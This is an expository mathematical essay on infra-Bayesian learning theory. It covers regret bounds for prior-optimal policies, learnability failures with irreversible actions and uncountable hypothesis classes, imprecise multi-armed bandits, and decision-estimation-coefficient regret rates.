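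Theorists of adversarial learning usually compare the learner with the best fixed action in hindsight, which is a more demanding standard than knowing the law. Appel and Kosoy avoid that standard because, in some decision problems with adversarial transitions, regret measured this way grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

### Why an optimal policy learns

A prior is *non-dogmatic* if it gives every hypothesis in the class a positive weight. By the fifth claim, if the class is countable and learnable, any family of policies that is optimal for such a prior learns it. The third part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the same result for causal laws.

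Gelb argues there by contraposition, starting from a hypothesis that the optimal policies fail to learn. The proof assumes that their regret on it has a positive limit and exchanges that limit with the sum over hypotheses. But policies can fail to learn a hypothesis without their regret having a limit. For example, the regret might be 0.3 whenever 1 − γ is an even power of 1/10 and 0 whenever it is an odd power. Restricting the argument to the even powers repairs it, but a direct bound makes the repair unnecessary.

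Let ζ_i be the prior weight of hypothesis i and R_i(π) the regret of π against it. The prior-averaged regret Σ ζ_i R_i(π) is the average of the v\* values, which is the same for every policy, minus the average worst-case utility of π. A policy π\* that maximises the average utility therefore minimises the average regret. Regrets are never negative, so for any hypothesis j and any comparison policy π,

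ζ_j R_j(π\*) ≤ Σ ζ_i R_i(π\*) ≤ Σ ζ_i R_i(π).

The optimal policy's regret on j is at most the average regret of the comparison policy divided by ζ_j, the weight of j. If the weight is 0.1 and some policy has an average regret of 0.002, the optimal policy has regret at most 0.02 on j. For a policy that is optimal only up to δ, the bound increases by δ/ζ_j. With δ = 0.001, the regret on j is at most 0.03.

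Since the class is learnable, some family of comparison policies has regret tending to 0 on every hypothesis. For any ε > 0, finitely many hypotheses carry all but ε of the prior weight. Once γ is close enough to 1, the comparison policy's regret is at most ε on each of these and at most 1 on the rest, so its average regret is at most 2ε. The optimal policy's average regret is no larger, so its regret on hypothesis j is at most 2ε/ζ_j. Since ε is arbitrary, this regret tends to 0 as γ tends to 1, which proves the theorem.

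The argument uses only that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that the weights sum to 1. It also applies to belief functions, where the world reacts to the policy. It does not need an optimal policy to exist, because policies that get closer to optimal as γ approaches 1 are enough. It does not involve updating either, since dynamic consistency keeps the agent to the policy it chose at the outset.

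The bound is weak for hypotheses with small prior weights. Let s₁, s₂, s₃, … be an infinite list of bit sequences, and let hypothesis i be the law under which the even-round bits follow s_i and the odd-round bits may be anything. A simple policy predicts the even-round bits from the earliest sequence on the list that the observations have not contradicted. If hypothesis i is true, this policy makes at most i − 1 mistakes in even rounds, and each adds at most 1 − γ to its regret. With prior weights 2^−i, its average regret is at most 1 − γ, so the optimal policy's regret on hypothesis j is at most 2^j(1 − γ). For the tenth hypothesis at γ = 0.99999, this bound is about 0.01, while the simple policy's regret is at most 0.00009.

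### Irreversible actions

The theorem assumes that the class is learnable, and many small classes aren't. For example, suppose an agent faces two doors and can open only one. Under hypothesis A, opening the left door gives reward 1 in every round from then on, and opening the right door gives nothing. Under hypothesis B, the rewards are reversed. Waiting gives no reward and no information. An agent that immediately opens the left door has regret 0 on A and 1 on B, and one that immediately picks a door by tossing a fair coin has expected regret 1/2 on each. For every policy and every γ, the two regrets add up to at least 1.

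Each hypothesis is a single environment with finitely many actions and observations, and the agent has nothing left to decide after it opens a door. No assumption about compactness or continuity could make the class learnable, because the agent can't find out which door is ruinous without opening one. If it could first spend one round reading a label on the doors, the class would be learnable with a regret of 1 − γ.

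The prior-weight bound is exact in this example. With weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, the optimal policy opens the left door. Its average regret is 0.1, so the bound on its regret against B is 0.1/0.1 = 1, which equals its regret if B is true.

In infra-Bayesianism, the class can be made learnable by replacing A and B with one law that contains both environments, but this does not help the agent. Every deterministic policy now has a worst-case utility of 0, so v\* is 0 and every policy has zero regret. The agent is guaranteed only a utility of at least 0. Learnability therefore has to be judged together with v\*, since a vaguer hypothesis is easier to learn but guarantees less utility.

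### Where topology returns

A prior can give positive weight to at most countably many hypotheses. If the class is uncountable, some hypotheses therefore get zero weight, and the bound does not apply to them. The theorem can then fail, even with finitely many actions and observations.

Take one hypothesis for every infinite string of bits. In each round, the environment shows the next bit of the string. The agent again has two doors and may open one, once. Opening the left door gives reward 1 in every round from then on, unless the string is all zeros, in which case only the right door does. Let the prior be the distribution of fair coin tosses, which gives each string weight 0 but positive weight to the set of strings that share any given finite beginning.

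This class is learnable. The agent can wait for up to k rounds, open the left door as soon as a 1 appears, and open the right door if it sees k zeros. If k is about 1/√(1 − γ), then as γ approaches 1, k grows without limit and the loss from waiting, 1 − γ^k, tends to 0. This loss is about 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. For any string that contains a 1, the agent sees the first 1 within k rounds once γ is close enough to 1. However, the policy that is optimal for the prior opens the left door at once, because doing so earns the maximum reward with probability 1 under the prior. The regret of this policy on the all-zeros string is 1 for every γ.

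Strings whose first 1 comes later and later converge to the all-zeros string, but the left door gives the reward for each of these strings and not for their limit. The corresponding environments converge to an environment outside the class, which displays only zeros and rewards the left door. Adding it makes the class unlearnable, because the class then contains two environments that display only zeros but differ in which door is ruinous. Closing a class of hypotheses can therefore destroy learnability, whereas closing a credal set never changes the value of a continuous payoff.

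The prior-weight bound still works if the hypotheses near j behave like j. Suppose a neighbourhood of j has prior weight w, and every policy's regret on each hypothesis in it is within c of its regret on j. Then the optimal policy's regret on j is at most its average regret divided by w, plus c. With w = 0.1, an average regret of 0.002 and c = 0.01, the bound is 0.03. In the example with strings, no neighbourhood of the all-zeros string gives a useful bound, because opening the left door has regret 1 on that string and 0 on all the others.

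As γ approaches 1, the neighbourhood usually has to shrink. Coins with chances of heads 0.50 and 0.51 are hard to tell apart in 100 tosses but easy in 100,000, so over a long horizon a policy can treat them quite differently. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the weight w falls, and the average regret must fall faster for the bound to be useful. How quickly w falls depends on the geometry of the class, specifically its dimension and the distance that defines the neighbourhoods.

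The example also shows that a class can be learnable without being *uniformly* learnable, which requires one regret bound to cover every hypothesis in the class. Regret tends to 0 on each string, but for any fixed γ no policy has low regret on all strings at once. A policy that opens the right door after k zeros loses everything on a string whose first 1 comes later, and a policy that never does so loses everything on the all-zeros string. The published results on regret rates are about uniform learning, the stronger property.

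### Regret rates for bandits

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees an outcome. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm an unknown credal set instead of an unknown distribution. In every round, an adversary who knows the whole history picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set. Regret is the undiscounted sum over N rounds, so learning means that regret grows more slowly than N.

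In one of the thesis's examples, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The expected number of trips on one road is an unknown constant. The expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema is another unknown constant, but the split between the two can change arbitrarily from day to day, including in response to the lights. A hypothesis is therefore a pair of numbers, and its credal set contains every distribution of traffic with these two expectations. There are infinitely many settings of the lights, and a small change in the setting may cause a large change in traffic, so the standard methods for bandits with fixed distributions or adversarial rewards do not apply.

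The regret bound assumes that the sets of arms, outcomes and hypotheses are compact and that the reward is continuous. It also requires that:

- a credal set constrains only the expected outcome, as in the traffic example;
- the permitted expected outcomes form a flat slice through the set of all outcomes, given by linear equations;
- the reward is convex in the outcome and changes no faster than the outcome does;
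- the hypotheses lie in a finite-dimensional vector space, and the equations depend linearly on the hypothesis.

The algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses. It picks the one with the highest worst-case value and plays the best arm for that hypothesis until the average outcome narrows the set substantially. If the chosen hypothesis correctly describes the outcomes of this arm, the agent earns at least what it would earn if it knew the true hypothesis. Otherwise, the outcomes soon rule the chosen hypothesis out. Regret over N rounds grows as √N, apart from logarithmic factors, so regret per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples.

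The rate improves to ln N if the hypotheses are separated by a positive gap. This gap condition applies to any hypothesis whose value is at least as high as the true one's and whose best arm would be a mistake under the true one. For that arm, the expected outcomes that the two hypotheses permit must be at least some fixed distance apart. At a million rounds, ln N is about 14 and √N is 1,000, though the constants multiplying them also differ.

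Compactness alone does not give these rates. The √N bound also contains 1/S, where S is the smallest sine of the angle at which a slice meets the boundary of the outcome set. If a slice is nearly tangent to the boundary, a small error in the average outcome leaves the agent very uncertain about the worst case. Kosoy gives an example that shows both that some dependence on S is unavoidable and why the credal sets have to be given by equations.

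In the limiting case of this example, an outcome is a point in a D-dimensional ball of radius 1, an arm is a direction, and the reward is the component of the outcome in that direction. Each hypothesis also corresponds to a direction u, and under it the expected outcome has a component of at most 1/2 along u, so the permitted set is the ball with a cap cut off. The best arm is the direction opposite to u, which guarantees a reward of −1/2. Any arm more than 60° away from that direction guarantees only −1, since the adversary can answer with the outcome exactly opposite to the arm. From such an answer, the agent learns only that u is not within 60° of that outcome. In 20 dimensions, this rules out about 1% of the possible directions, and the percentage falls exponentially as D grows.

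The thesis proves that in this limit the regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)).

| Dimension D | 4 | 5 | 11 | 20 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of N in the lower bound | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Although each hypothesis has only D parameters, and the arms, outcomes and hypotheses all form compact sets, no exponent below 1 works for every D. The class may still be learnable for any particular D, but the time needed can become impractical. The requirement of linear equations is restrictive because the theory's hypotheses are supposed to express partial knowledge, which often takes the form of an inequality, such as "the chance of heads is at most 1/4".

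### Regret rates for general decisions

Appel and Kosoy drop the requirement of flat slices and allow any class of models, where a model assigns a closed convex set of distributions to each action. An action can be a whole policy for an episode, so the framework includes episodic reinforcement learning. They call a class learnable if some algorithm's worst-case regret over the class after T rounds grows no faster than T^p for some p below 1.

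The main tool is the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which measures how much reward the agent may miss while learning little. Given its current predictions and a tolerance ε, the agent picks a random mixture of actions. An opponent then looks for a model under which the agent misses a lot of reward, but which these actions would distinguish from the predictions by at most ε. The coefficient is the agent's loss under its best mixture, and the coefficient of a class is the worst case over predictions. A model counts as indistinguishable if the predicted distribution is close to some member of its credal set, even if the set contains many other distributions, because permitting more than what happens is not evidence against a model.

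The class is learnable if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε and the agent can predict outcomes well enough, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε. The bounds leave a gap between these two conditions. Ignoring the contribution of prediction error, a coefficient proportional to √ε gives an upper bound of T^(3/4) and a lower bound of T^(1/2) on the regret.

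For finitely many models and outcomes, an algorithm that works like a betting market makes the predictions. Each model has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth stays the same whatever the outcome. If a model is true, its bettor tends to profit whenever the odds are outside the model's credal set. No bettor can hold more than the total wealth, so with probability 1 − δ the total squared error is at most ln(2n/δ), where n is the number of models. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and it is about 12 for a thousand models and δ = 0.01.

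Predictions that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. Suppose the true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm, the arm always gives 0.8, and the algorithm keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction counts as perfectly accurate because it is consistent with the true model, but the agent overestimates the arm forever. Appel and Kosoy add a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards fall short of the predictions. This keeps the total overestimate to the order of √T.

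An infinite class needs a covering argument. The *covering number* at scale ε is the smallest number of models in the class such that every other model is within ε of one of them for every action. The algorithm enlarges the credal set of each model in the cover by ε and runs the betting market on the enlarged models. The true model need not be in the cover, because enlarging a nearby model in the cover gives a model that is also true. A Bayesian can't do this, because a single distribution can't be enlarged to include its neighbours.

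Compactness matters at this step because a compact class has a finite covering number at every scale. A class that is not totally bounded has infinite covering numbers at small scales, which makes the bound vacuous. The rate depends on how fast the covering numbers grow as the scale ε shrinks. If they grow like ε^−d, then a scale of 1/√T keeps the total squared error to about d·ln T plus a constant, or roughly 55 for d = 4 and a million rounds. The choice of distance affects d. Appel and Kosoy use the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities, rather than a metric for weak-\* convergence. Their covering result requires finitely many outcomes, in which case the two distances give the same convergent sequences but can give different covering numbers.

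For the linear problems of the 2024 thesis, the new analysis reduces the dependence on the dimension Z of the hypothesis space from Z² to Z. For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, it gives a regret bound of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound was of order H²(SA)^(1/3)T^(2/3), but one factor of H in it comes from a different scale for rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower once T exceeds S⁷A, which is 20 million episodes for 10 states and 2 actions.

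The algorithm for these decision processes uses credal sets defined by inequalities, which caused trouble in the ball, but here the agent has few actions to try. Each hypothesis specifies one of A actions in every state and a guaranteed minimum for that action, and A appears in the bound. In the ball, the number of directions to try is exponential in the dimension.

Neither the thesis nor the later paper addresses computing time. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm has regret proportional to √T for robust decision processes. Kosoy and Pathak later studied computational complexity for robust bandits.

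### A prior over worst-case laws

In the comments on Gelb's post about learnability, a reader asked why an agent that takes the worst case within each law should average over laws, as though the law were chosen at random. Another question was how to justify assigning probabilities to laws when the truth is supposed to lie outside the hypothesis space.

Kosoy replied that averaging is optional. The published regret bounds are uniform and use no prior. One could also use a set of priors, of which a single prior and the uniform worst case are special cases. On the question of justification, Kosoy answered that the class probably contains a true partial description, whose weight can come from the weights of exact descriptions. One can start with a prior over exact descriptions of the world that favours simple ones. These descriptions are too complex for any agent to use, so one can replace each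 with a manageable law that contains it and inherits its weight.

Kosoy also suggested interpreting the prior without beliefs about laws, as a way of requiring low regret on every hypothesis but allowing more on complicated ones, which take longer to learn. By the prior-weight bound, regret on a hypothesis with weight ζ_j is at most 1/ζ_j times the average, so the weights can be chosen according to how much regret is acceptable on each hypothesis. This defence is more convincing because the weights do not behave like probabilities that the laws are true. An agent could be certain of both "every bit is 0" and "every even bit is 0", since a world in which every bit is 0 satisfies both, but their weights can't add up to more than 1.

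Under a simplicity prior, though, the average regret must be very small to guarantee low regret on all but the simplest laws. A law that takes 20 bits to specify has a weight of about one in a million, so guaranteeing a regret of 0.01 on it requires an average regret below one in a hundred million.

If a set of priors replaces the single prior, maximising worst-case utility may not give low regret. Suppose that under one law every action pays 0.1, while under another the right button pays 1 and the left button pays 0.1. If the agent allows every prior over the two laws, the first law limits its worst-case utility to 0.1 whatever it does, so every policy is optimal, including always pressing the left button. That policy has a regret of 0.9 on the second law, even though always pressing the right button has no regret on either. The bound fails because the average of the v\* values depends on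 which prior is worst, so maximising worst-case utility no longer minimises regret. An agent that minimises its worst-case average regret over the set of priors presses the right button.
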